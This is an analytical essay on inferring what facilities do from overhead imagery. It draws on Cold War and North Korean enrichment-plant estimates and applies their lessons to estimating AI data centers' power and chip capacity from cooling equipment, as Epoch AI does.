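The CIA called a large complex south of Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, Unidentified Research and Development Facility 3, or URDF-3. Major General George Keegan, the head of US Air Force intelligence, believed that the Soviet Union was building a weapon there that would destroy missiles with a beam of charged particles. After retiring in January 1977, he took his case to the press. That May, the trade journal *Aviation Week & Space Technology* announced a Soviet breakthrough, and the New York Times (1977) reported the claim.

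The site actually tested reactors for nuclear rockets, which heat hydrogen and expel it through a nozzle. Western specialists clarified most of the details when they visited in September 1992. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares what Keegan's side had inferred from each feature with what the visitors learned.

| What the images and sensors showed | Beam-weapon reading | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
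| Building about 60 by 210 meters, with walls reportedly 3 meters thick | Housing for a particle accelerator and its power source | Test hall that served three reactors |
| Steel spheres about 18 meters across, set in granite | Stores for energy from nuclear explosions or electrical pulses | Liquid hydrogen tanks |
| Railway tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supply for cooling the beam tubes | Supply for the tanks |
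| Rings of sensors around the building | Instruments to track the beam or measure its impact | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames with traces of tritium | Tests of the weapon | Tests of rocket reactors in the open air |

The row on the sensors is the most instructive. American analysts first thought the sensors monitored drifting clouds of gas, which was close to the truth. Some then dropped this explanation because the rings were laid out so precisely, which a beam weapon seemed to explain better.

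Most senior officials did not believe Keegan. President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the CIA all denied that there had been a breakthrough. Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected that the argument needed a series of worst-case assumptions to be true at once. But the skeptics had no better explanation, and Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested nuclear rocket tests as one. The United States had already closed its nuclear rocket program, the Soviet Union had not announced one, and no space mission seemed to need one. Soviet managers also scheduled their tests for hours when American satellites were not overhead. CIA analysts later wrote, though, that the Soviets had worked on reactors for rocket propulsion for more than 30 years.

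Pike, a long-standing critic of such weapons programs, also thinks the alarm helped expand American work on beam weapons, including a laser program that began in 1978. His account leaves some questions open. The tests that American sensors reportedly detected around 1976 do not match the dates the Soviets later gave, and Soviet scientists did use one reactor to try out ideas for lasers.

### The design the analyst expects

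In all four cases, analysts compared images with designs they already had in mind. They did not expect electromagnetic separation in Iraq, and they did not consider that URDF-3 might be for nuclear rockets. At Kumchang-ri they expected a site like Yongbyon and found dams and tunnels that fit. At Al Kibar they could have recognized such a site, but the builders had hidden the parts analysts would have compared.

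Leaving out one plausible explanation can make an analyst far too confident in another. Suppose an analyst gives a beam weapon a 1 percent chance and ordinary industry 99 percent, and each of the five features in the table is independent and four times as likely at a beam-weapon site as at an ordinary one. Together the features multiply the odds by 4^5, or 1,024, and the analyst ends up 91 percent sure of a beam weapon. If the analyst adds a rocket test site to the list, also with a starting chance of 1 percent, and it explains each feature just as well, the same evidence leaves the beam weapon and the rocket site at 48 percent each. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a feature that only one of them would have, because more pictures of the same five features would not help.

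If analysts give an explanation zero probability, no evidence can raise it, which is roughly what happened with calutrons. This is hard to guard against because nobody can list every possible use of a building. That suggests leaving some probability for uses nobody has thought of, which the CIA's label for URDF-3 ("Unidentified Research and Development Facility") did better than Keegan's theory.

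Analysts still have good reason to match pictures to known designs. This worked for Soviet missile sites in 1961, and it works whenever the other side builds to a standard pattern and does not disguise it.

Inspectors and a defector settled the case in Iraq, photographs from inside settled Al Kibar, a negotiated visit settled Kumchang-ri, and the end of the Soviet Union settled Semipalatinsk. More images of the finished buildings did not settle any of the four cases.

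### What an AI data center looks like

Large data centers are easier to recognize than calutron plants because almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features.

Three features visible from above can help identify a data center. The first is cooling equipment, in rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few fans several feet across, and air-cooled chillers have many small ones. The second is a row of backup generators, usually diesel, along the sides of the building. They look like narrow rectangles without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks. The third is a substation, which in the United States is normally an open gray lot with transformers and metal frames, though elsewhere it may be indoors.

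An analyst learns much less from the building itself. The Federation of American Scientists describes the typical data hall as the largest building on its site, with a flat, pale roof, but that description also fits a warehouse. The federation therefore looks at what surrounds the building. If there are only trucks and loading bays, it is probably a warehouse. xAI's Colossus in Memphis occupies a former appliance factory and is recognizable as a data center by the equipment xAI put around it, which includes an unusual combination of cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

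Analysts can also misjudge the equipment. Epoch AI's staff first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and their model produced a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. If the estimate had been off by only 30 percent, it would have looked plausible and they might have missed the mistake. Equipment near a hall may also be unrelated to it. The federation warns that a neighboring substation may serve other customers, much as the dams at Kumchang-ri did not serve a reactor.

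### Lookalikes

Factories are harder to rule out than warehouses because many have their own substations and cooling towers. Suppose a region has 10 AI data centers and 1,000 other large industrial buildings, and that a fifth of the others have a substation, a fifth have outside cooling and a fifth have rows of generators. If these features were independent, only 8 of the 1,000 would have all three. But they tend to occur together, since a factory that uses a lot of power also has a lot of heat to remove. If half of the buildings with a substation have outside cooling, and a fifth of those have generators, the number rises to 20. A check for all three features that catches 9 of the 10 data centers would then flag 29 sites, and more than two-thirds of them would be false alarms. Permits, company records or a closer look can rule out most of these, but each one takes time to check.

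Cryptocurrency mines use as much power per building as many data centers and also need a substation and many fans. Miners can usually tolerate an interruption, so they tend to do without backup generators, and many house their machines in containers or long sheds. Backup generators are therefore the best clue that a site is a data center, but they may be becoming less reliable as a clue. Epoch AI has found that some sites have far less backup capacity than their peak load, and that this is increasingly common among the largest AI data centers. Some mining companies have also converted their sites to AI, so a site correctly labeled as a mine in 2023 may now be an AI data center.

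Ordinary cloud halls, which run websites, databases and business software, are the closest match to AI halls because they have all three features. AI servers draw more power per square meter of floor, so an AI hall should have more cooling for its size. But this is only a difference of degree, and a half-empty AI hall can look like a full conventional one. Epoch AI's focus on sites opened since 2024 helps, because companies were by then building specifically for AI. The opening date and the owner's name therefore provide evidence of a site's purpose that the image doesn't.

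A real AI data center can also lack the most important sign, visible cooling fans. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Its cooling system is hard to analyze from above, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. The group's staff recognized the Mississippi sites only because they resembled an Amazon building they already knew. If a less familiar company or a state that publishes nothing had built them, an analyst who insisted on seeing fans would have missed them. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. That is plausible, but it doesn't make existing buildings easier to identify.

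A data center can be built without outdoor fans. Like the reactor at Al Kibar, one beside a river or the sea could send its heat into the water through buried pipes. Removing 100 MW while warming the water by 10°C takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, a modest flow for a large river. A builder can also put more than 100 MW of transformers indoors and bring in the power underground, as Iraq did at Tarmiya. There are ordinary commercial reasons for these choices, so the builder of a hall with no visible fans or transformers may not be hiding anything.

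### The dispute over what pictures can tell

Heim and Pilz objected in 2024 that images reveal little about a site's chips or power use. Their objection applies even after an analyst has correctly identified a data center, because the same hall could hold ordinary cloud processors or AI accelerators, and only the accelerators would matter much under a limit on AI compute.

The Federation of American Scientists replied in 2026 that images can still confirm construction and support rough estimates of capacity. Its case studies support this, but in both of them the researcher knew from the start that the site was a data center and whose it was. The federation also concedes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since the buildings may be too generic to recognize. Its reply therefore applies only to sites that somebody has already identified. The remaining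 disagreement is about power, which the federation thinks analysts can estimate roughly from cooling units and substations.

For a declared site, the federation's position seems right. A government that receives a list of data centers can check from above whether each one exists, whether it has about as much equipment as the owner claims, and whether the owner is building new halls. For an undeclared building, Heim and Pilz have the stronger case, because telling a violation from a bank's server hall would depend on the chips inside.

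Knowing which chips a site holds would still not show what the operator does with them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the details for a particular site, including who uses it and how much of it, are often secret. In 2008, American officials were similarly confident about the reactor at Al Kibar but unsure about the weapons program.

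Analysts have the best view before the roof goes on. The federation points out that images taken during construction can show a hall's foundations, which may help analysts work out how the builders plan to arrange the rows of racks. The photographs that exposed Al Kibar were also taken during construction. Because the roof goes on well before a data center opens, someone has to be photographing the site before there is much reason to suspect it.

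## Inferring output from size and power supply: uranium enrichment

Once analysts know what a site is for, they have to estimate how much it can produce. The best historical parallel for a data center is a uranium enrichment plant. Both are large halls of identical machines that run around the clock on electricity, and their products can't be seen from above. A big enrichment plant's yearly output of weapon-grade uranium would fit in a truck or two, and an AI model leaves its data center through a cable. American analysts therefore estimated enrichment plants' output from their inputs, mainly electricity.

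### Electricity as a yardstick

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium is 90 percent or more. Engineers measure the work of getting from one to the other in separative work units, or units for short. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 200 of them. An analyst who knows how much power a plant draws, and how much electricity it needs per unit, can calculate the output:

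units per year = power in kilowatts × hours of operation / kilowatt-hours per unit

The big plants of the 1950s used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas against porous barriers, and the lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, pass through slightly more often. Each stage, or pass through a barrier, raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent. Going from natural to weapon-grade uranium multiplies that ratio by about 1,260, which takes at least 1,660 stages in theory (ln 1,260 / ln 1.0043). A plant that yields a useful amount needs more than twice as many, each with its own compressor.

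A centrifuge instead spins the gas in a tall cylinder, so the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each machine separates the two kinds of molecule far better than a barrier does, and a rotor spinning in a vacuum needs little power to keep going.

Diffusion takes roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work, and modern centrifuges take roughly 50. A 100 MW supply provides 876 million kilowatt-hours in a year, enough for about 350,000 units by diffusion or about 17.5 million by centrifuge. The power line to the site would look the same in both cases, but the plant could produce 1.75 tons of weapon-grade uranium by diffusion or almost 90 tons by centrifuge.

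A 10 percent error in the estimated power supply changes the output estimate by about 10 percent, but assuming the wrong enrichment process can throw it off by a factor of 50. A partial change of process can also cause a large error. If the operator of a 100 MW diffusion plant switched a tenth of the power to modern centrifuges, total output would rise to about 2.1 million units, six times the original, with no change in the electricity supply.

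### The Soviet plants

In 1954 American agencies described Soviet enrichment capacity as one of the most serious gaps in their knowledge of the Soviet nuclear program. They closed much of this gap over the next decade. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by 1965 they had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced material for bombs. They had also estimated the power supplied to the diffusion plants with reasonable accuracy by combining overhead photographs with an analysis of the electricity grid.

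They still rated their estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of output, as very uncertain. Better estimates would have required detailed knowledge of Soviet diffusion equipment and how the operators ran it, which no camera or distant sensor could provide.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union was switching from diffusion to centrifuges. A pilot centrifuge plant began operating at Novouralsk, in the Urals, in 1957. The first part of a much larger plant was running there by 1962, and the whole plant by 1964. In July 1964 a National Intelligence Estimate judged significant centrifuge production unlikely because the diffusion complex was so large.

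This made some sense, since a government with a much cheaper method might be expected to stop powering the old one. But the diffusion plants already existed and worked, and Soviet managers had no need to shut them down before the new machines had proved themselves. The analysts' best tool could also barely detect the change. Modern centrifuges could match a 100 MW diffusion plant on about 2 MW. The early Soviet machines surely needed more than that, but probably still too little to stand out on a regional grid.

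Analysts had considered that the Soviet Union might be using centrifuges, though they had not considered calutrons in Iraq. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge project after the Second World War, even patented the design in the West when he returned home. Bukharin quotes Nikolai Sinev, the Soviet chief designer in the 1950s, as explaining that Moscow did not protest because officials preferred to let the West go on thinking that Soviet enrichment depended on diffusion. The Soviet use of centrifuges stayed secret for more than 30 years.

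Bukharin gives no output for the early centrifuges. It may have been small next to the diffusion plants' output, in which case the centrifuges caused little error in the American total for 1964. That error would have grown each year as centrifuges took over more of the enrichment, and careful measurement of the power supply would not have exposed it.

### Lanzhou and Baotou

China's first bomb surprised American analysts even though they had good pictures of the plant that made its uranium. Photographs from September 1959 showed a long, nearly finished hall at Lanzhou, in northwestern China. The CIA still did not know in April 1962 that it was a gaseous diffusion plant, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. By mid-1963 analysts had recognized the plant because it resembled Soviet ones, and they began estimating what it could do.

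The Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex* estimates that about 100 MW could reach the enrichment plant. It bases this on how much load the transformers in the plant's substation could carry, and on how much output from Lanzhou's thermal power station, which could generate 200 to 250 MW, was left over after the city's other needs. It also calculates how much heat the cooling towers could remove and how much equipment the hall could hold, and both results are consistent with 100 MW.

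They also argued from floor area. The hall measured roughly 580 by 46 meters, which they thought was enough room for about 1,800 compressor stages. Producing weapon-grade uranium would take about 4,000. They concluded that the plant could make only low-enriched uranium, suitable for reactors, until China built another hall of similar size beside it.

The July 1963 special estimate, in the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, added that photographs showed only 2 of a probable 38 transformers in place alongside the building. It concluded that Lanzhou could produce weapon-grade uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more likely in 1968 or 1969. But the plant began producing 90 percent enriched uranium in January 1964, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. That was six months after the estimate, too soon for China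 to have finished a second hall.

In March 1963, a spy flight photographed a heavily guarded site at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. The site was a component plant that made uranium tetrafluoride, an ingredient for the enrichment process, but analysts mistook it for a plutonium reactor. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, write that the site also resembled a French plutonium reactor, which apparently persuaded the analysts that it was one. The July estimate described a small air-cooled reactor of about 30 MW that could supply one or two crude bombs a year. China's real plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, was years from operation.

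This mistake determined the next year's forecast. In August 1964 satellite photographs of Lop Nor, in the western desert, showed bunkers and a 325-foot tower inside a partly finished ring almost four miles across. The CIA's special estimate *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) correctly identified a nuclear test site and said it could be ready in about two months, but argued that China would have nothing to test. The CIA thought that Baotou had probably started up in early 1964 and that plutonium from it would not be ready until mid-1965 at the earliest. It described Lanzhou as "incomplete." It admitted that preparing a test site with no device nearly ready was incongruous, but attributed this to uneven progress in a country short of experts. On balance, it expected no test before the end of the year.

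Some people read the evidence better. The physicists Albert and Richard Latter told the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that anyone would build the test tower without planning to use it soon. Burr and Richelson report that Taiwan's intelligence services believed the Lanzhou plant was active during 1963, and that nobody in Washington seems to have believed this.

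On October 15, CIA scientists revised the forecast and predicted a test within six to eight months. China tested the next day. American aircraft flying from Japan collected debris, and the Atomic Energy Commission found that the bomb had used uranium-235.

Even this did not settle where the uranium had come from. According to a State Department intelligence report of November 2, summarized in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), the agencies did not believe that Lanzhou had run long enough, knew of no other Chinese source, and found it hard to imagine that Moscow had supplied the material. Three weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the uranium had come from Lanzhou after all. That winter, a U-2 with infrared sensors confirmed that the plant was running.

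The test took place within the range of dates given in July 1963. The drafters had said that a first test could come in early 1964 but that ordinary difficulties would delay it to late 1964 or 1965. They had assumed that Baotou was producing plutonium, which it was not, so the accurate forecast is not evidence that their method was reliable.

At Lanzhou the analysts had the right process and probably a fair idea of the available power, but they got the size of the hall wrong. *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, reports that this early measurement error left estimates of China's enrichment capacity uncertain for decades. The rule that weapon-grade production needed twice the space may also have been wrong. The drafters also relied on photographs taken in March and June 1963, when builders were still installing equipment.

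Power was a weak guide to Lanzhou's output for a different reason. The federation cites estimates that the plant made 150 to 330 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year in the 1960s, which would take 30,000 to 66,000 units. At 2,500 kilowatt-hours each, 100 MW would have produced at least five times as much. Either the plant drew much less power than the lines could carry, or its equipment was much less efficient than is usual for diffusion. Transformers and cooling towers indicate only the most power a plant could use, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

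Later estimates of China's total stock were too high. *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (Zhang) notes that independent researchers had put it at 17 to 26 tons of highly enriched uranium. *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China* (Zhang 2017) used new Chinese sources to reconstruct how the plants had operated and arrived at a significantly lower figure than most of those. The agencies, by contrast, had expected too little from Lanzhou in 1963. A bad conversion factor is hard to correct with a standard allowance because it can err in either direction.

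Sometimes the analysts lacked even the quantities that imagery can usually show. China's second diffusion plant, at Jinkouhe, stood in a gorge that was usually under cloud. The last good satellite image available for American estimates in 1972 and 1974 was from August 1968, when the foundations of the two halls were taking shape. The agencies first expected the plant to be fully operational in late 1974, then in 1975. According to Chinese official histories and a study of workers' radiation exposure, both cited by Arms Control Wonk, the plant started in 1970, though Zhang's earlier article lists 1975.

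### North Korea's centrifuge halls

Power supply is no longer useful for inferring output when a plant uses centrifuges. In November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a fuel fabrication site at Yongbyon that satellites could photograph at any time. Hecker recounts in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that they showed him a recently finished enrichment facility there with 2,000 centrifuges. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that December, Hecker (2010) was not surprised that North Korea had an enrichment program but was "stunned by the size and sophistication" of the facility.

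North Korea had apparently built the plant since April 2009, when IAEA inspectors lost access to the country. World Nuclear News' *North Korean enrichment plant revealed* gives its capacity as 8,000 separative work units a year, or four per centrifuge. If the plant worked only for weapons, it could make about 40 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two simple bombs. At 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, it would need an average of only 46 kilowatts, about what 40 American homes use. Even if it used ten times as much, nobody could detect it from the power lines of a large nuclear complex.

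The analyst is left with floor area, and has to guess how much of the building holds centrifuges and how closely they stand, then multiply the number of machines by the output of each. Output per machine depends on the model. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, judged that North Korea had copied the P2, which is more advanced than the P1 that Iran had installed in large numbers. Iran's P1s each produced roughly one separative work unit a year. The same hall filled with P1s would have had about a quarter of the capacity under an identical roof.

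Floor area is more reliable for comparing plants that use the same equipment. Arms Control Wonk (2013) found that a Chinese centrifuge plant at Hanzhong has two halls of 60 by 150 meters, while its sister plant at Lanzhou has two of 130 by 150 meters. Hanzhong therefore has a little under half the floor space. As long as both plants use the same generation of centrifuges, it also has about half the capacity, whatever each machine can do.

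Outsiders still estimate North Korea's capacity this way. *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a September 2026 IAEA statement that a new building at Yongbyon could house up to 28 cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges. If each cascade holds 330 centrifuges and each centrifuge produces four units a year, the 2010 rate, a full building would produce about 37,000 units a year, enough for 185 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. If North Korea has since doubled the output of its centrifuges, the building could produce 370 kilograms a year when full, or 185 kilograms with only half the floor filled.

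Construction has continued since. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported work at North Korea's original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) carried the IAEA's statement that the extension was externally complete by late October, some six weeks after work began. Satellites can follow the walls and roof almost week by week, but nobody outside the country has counted the centrifuges, so these capacity estimates can't be checked against a known number.

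Specialists long disagreed about whether Kangson, a site near Pyongyang, enriched uranium at all. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that its fences, monuments and visits by dignitaries were common to many important North Korean institutions, and that defectors' reports could be years out of date. The article was also skeptical because the case for enrichment rested partly on a single large building that was assumed to hold the centrifuges. By September 2026 the IAEA was describing Kangson as an enrichment site with an expanded annex in operation, based on satellite images and photographs published by North Korean state media. This was better evidence than anyone had in 2020, but the North Korean government had chosen which photographs to release.

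### What carries over to chips

In the Soviet case, analysts measured the visible quantity well but applied a conversion factor that was years out of date. The same can happen with a data center, because an operator can swap old accelerators for newer ones without changing the building, the substation or the cooling equipment. Each new generation of chips improves efficiency by far less than fiftyfold, but new generations arrive every year or two, whereas enrichment plants changed process once in several decades. If computing per watt improved by 40 percent a year, a conversion factor three years out of date would give an estimate of little more than a third of the true capacity.

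An outdated conversion factor makes an estimate too low only if the operator has kept up with newer technology. A country that can't buy the newest chips may be running older or less efficient ones, and an analyst who assumes current American hardware would then overestimate its computing capacity. Lanzhou is the closer precedent for such a country, since the plant's output was far below what the standard figure for diffusion would imply.

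Analysts of AI can track chip sales, an advantage the CIA lacked with Soviet centrifuges. The Soviet state designed, built and used its own centrifuges and sold none. A few companies design most AI chips, sell them commercially and publish their speed and power use. An analyst who knows when a hall opened therefore knows which chips its owner could have bought, and sales figures give an upper bound on how many of the newest ones exist. This information helps less where buyers smuggle chips or resell them privately. It helps least with a state that makes its own chips and does not publish how many, which is close to the Soviet position in 1964.

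Electricity also remains a better guide to data centers than it was to centrifuge plants. Centrifuges cut the power needed for a bomb program so much that a plant's demand could go unnoticed within the ordinary load of an industrial site. AI companies have instead used more efficient chips to do more computing, and their largest sites draw more power than ever. But electricity is a weaker guide if an agreement limits computing to a fixed number of operations, because each generation of chips needs less power to reach that limit, so a violator can use a smaller site.

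Within days of the Chinese test, airborne debris gave enrichment analysts a sample of the product. It showed that they had been wrong about the material, so they reexamined Lanzhou. A training run leaves no comparable evidence in the air. A published model gives only a loose indication of the computing used to train it, because algorithms keep improving, and a secret model gives none.

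## Estimating a data center's compute from pictures

Once analysts know that a building is an AI data center, they can use satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computing equipment could use. They can then work out, mostly from sales records, which chips are probably using that power. Epoch AI publishes its formulas for both steps along with its results, and companies have since disclosed the capacity of a few of the sites.

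### From fans to megawatts

The heat a data center has to remove about equals the electricity it uses, so its cooling capacity is a rough measure of its power. The analyst first identifies the type of cooling. A cooling tower evaporates some of its water to cool the rest. An air-cooled chiller uses a refrigeration circuit and blows air over the hot side. An air-cooled condenser, or dry cooler, blows air past hot pipes without evaporating anything.

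The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and the area each unit covers. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's capacity from these features. It uses one model for chillers, based on the number of fans, and a different one for cooling towers. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

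total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is a little more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) normally means the energy a whole site uses over a period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Peak PUE is the same ratio calculated with maximum power instead of energy, and it is usually slightly higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

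Suppose an analyst counts 50 chillers and uses the model to estimate that each has a capacity of 2.3 MW, for a total of 115 MW. With a cooling overhead of 1.15, the IT power is 100 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site could draw 140 MW. News reports often give a site's power without specifying whether it is IT power or total power, and mistaking total power for IT power here would overstate IT power by 40 percent.

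If the owner has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment other than the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this formula more than the cooling model but can rarely use it, because few owners disclose the number.

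### From megawatts to chips

For most sites, the analyst has to reverse that formula:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

Chip power is the maximum that one AI chip draws by itself, and the server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking in the same server. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell-generation chips. The number in the last formula is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that most frontier training runs use.

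Nvidia's data sheet lists a maximum of 700 watts for the H100. Multiplied by the factor of 1.74, that comes to 1,218 watts per chip, so a hall with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 82,000 of them. The newer B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, so the same hall would hold about 57,000. But each B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the hall would have the computing power of about 144,000 H100s. Estimates from the same picture can differ by a factor of 1.75, depending on which chip is assumed.

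Both figures are probably somewhat high, because 1.74 is too low for many real servers. At a rough 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the hall would hold about 71,000 H100s. Nvidia lists a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s, or 1.79 kilowatts per chip. With the IT overhead, that becomes 2.04 kilowatts, so the hall would hold about 49,000 B200s. The chips in that server are also slightly slower than those in the 72-chip rack. *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*, a copy of Nvidia's specifications from the reseller Exxact, lists speeds equivalent to 2.3 H100s per chip in an eight-chip server and 2.5 in the rack.

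| Chips assumed in a 100 MW hall | Kilowatts per chip, with overheads | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, factor of 1.74 | 1.22 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| H100, rough allowance | 1.4 | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| B200, factor of 1.74 | 1.74 | 57,000 | 144,000 |
| B200, eight-chip server | 2.04 | 49,000 | 112,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, at the ratio Epoch AI uses for Horinger | 1.5 | 66,000 | 48,000 |

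The highest figure is three times the lowest. An analyst who picks the wrong row makes the same kind of mistake as one who confuses diffusion with centrifuges at an enrichment plant, but the possible error is much smaller.

Epoch AI infers which chips a hall contains from the date it opened and estimates of which chips its owner had, usually allowing three months between sale and installation. It assumes that a Microsoft hall opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains B200s, and that a Google hall opened in early 2026 contains a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

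The ownership figures are also estimates. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys, but it has said that its largest four or five customers account for roughly half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' total capital spending. For 2025, this puts Microsoft at about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue and Meta at about 13 percent. Epoch AI bases its figure for xAI's holdings on its own study of xAI's data centers. It doesn't use that figure when estimating what those data centers contain, because that would be circular.

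Terminology can also cause twofold errors. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s, but Epoch AI finds that when industry sources mention 50,000 GB200 chips, they usually mean 50,000 B200s. Nvidia also tends to advertise speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the listed figure, though most users don't benefit from it.

The conversion from power to compute changes over time, even for buildings with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assigns 79 MW of IT power to every building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska. It estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents for the building that opened in April 2024, 111,000 for the one that opened around June 2026, and 401,000 for a fifth building expected in 2028, ten times as much as the first.

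Chinese sites are harder to estimate because export controls affect which chips their owners can buy. In *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, Epoch AI assumes that a campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, runs on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and so converts 221 MW into 123,000 H100-equivalents. If the halls held recent Nvidia chips instead, the same power would support about 270,000. Epoch AI does not explicitly model how many chips smugglers have brought into mainland China, so its sales data are weakest for the sites whose estimates depend most on the choice of chip.

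### How accurate the power estimates are

Much of the uncertainty in the cooling model comes from the conditions in which the equipment operates, such as the outdoor temperature. A chiller removes less heat on a hot day than on a cool one. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it found the true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as an IT power figure based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Further analysis suggested that 80 percent of Epoch AI's IT power figures are off by a factor of 1.4 or less. For a site estimated at 100 MW, the true value would then be between about 71 and 140 MW four times out of five.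 If the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, 90 percent of estimates would be within a factor of about 1.5 of the true value, and about one in a hundred would be off by more than a factor of two.

The range of 77 to 118 percent overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was greater before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so the range shows how well the model fits sites used to tune it. Some of the reference values are also estimates. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide for a new site, though it is wider than the "surprisingly narrow margins" Epoch AI promised in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

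Epoch AI's published estimate for one Google building in Omaha nearly matched a figure derived from a permit. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit listed the towers' nominal flow as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW using standard industry conversions.

This supports the estimate of cooling capacity but not the conversion from cooling to IT power. Dividing 210.5 MW by 1.2, the highest overhead consistent with Epoch AI's default for Google, gives 175 MW, more than twice the 79 MW in Epoch AI's Omaha entry. Google may keep spare towers or run its towers well below their nominal rating. An analyst who saw the same seven towers in a country without public permits would probably have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of two.

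Epoch AI had six sources for the power of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Some reported the power directly, and others were estimates from the cooling equipment or the chips. They put each building's total power between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For IT power, it lists 103 MW per building, the figure that the site's developer, Crusoe, had reported. On September 10, 2026, an executive of Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six of the eight buildings were ready and represented 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* points out that this is exactly 103 MW per building.

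Crusoe also disclosed that each building has 50,000 Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A standard 72-chip Blackwell rack is rated at 140 kilowatts, according to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers. At that rate, 50,000 chips and the IT overhead come to 111 MW, within 8 percent of the disclosed power figure.

Epoch AI's final estimate for the Abilene data center was good, since it agreed with what the developer had said, but it is weaker evidence for the accuracy of satellite images. The highest of the six sources was 29 percent above that estimate. An analyst with only that source would have been far off, and sources of that kind may be the only ones available for a secretive state.

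Colossus 2, in Memphis, is a better test of the cooling model. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, and SpaceX gave details in a filing for its stock offering. In September 2025, images showed 121 air-cooled chillers that could support about 200 MW. The filing described a first cluster of about 110,000 Blackwell chips with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes that to mean server power, which comes to 239 MW with IT overhead. The estimate from the chillers was about 84 percent of that. By June 2026, the filing implied at least 946 MW, while the estimate from cooling was about 850 MW and the estimate from the power supply was about 900 MW, so both were 5 to 10 percent low. The comparison is a fair test only if the analysts made their cooling estimates before they read the filing.

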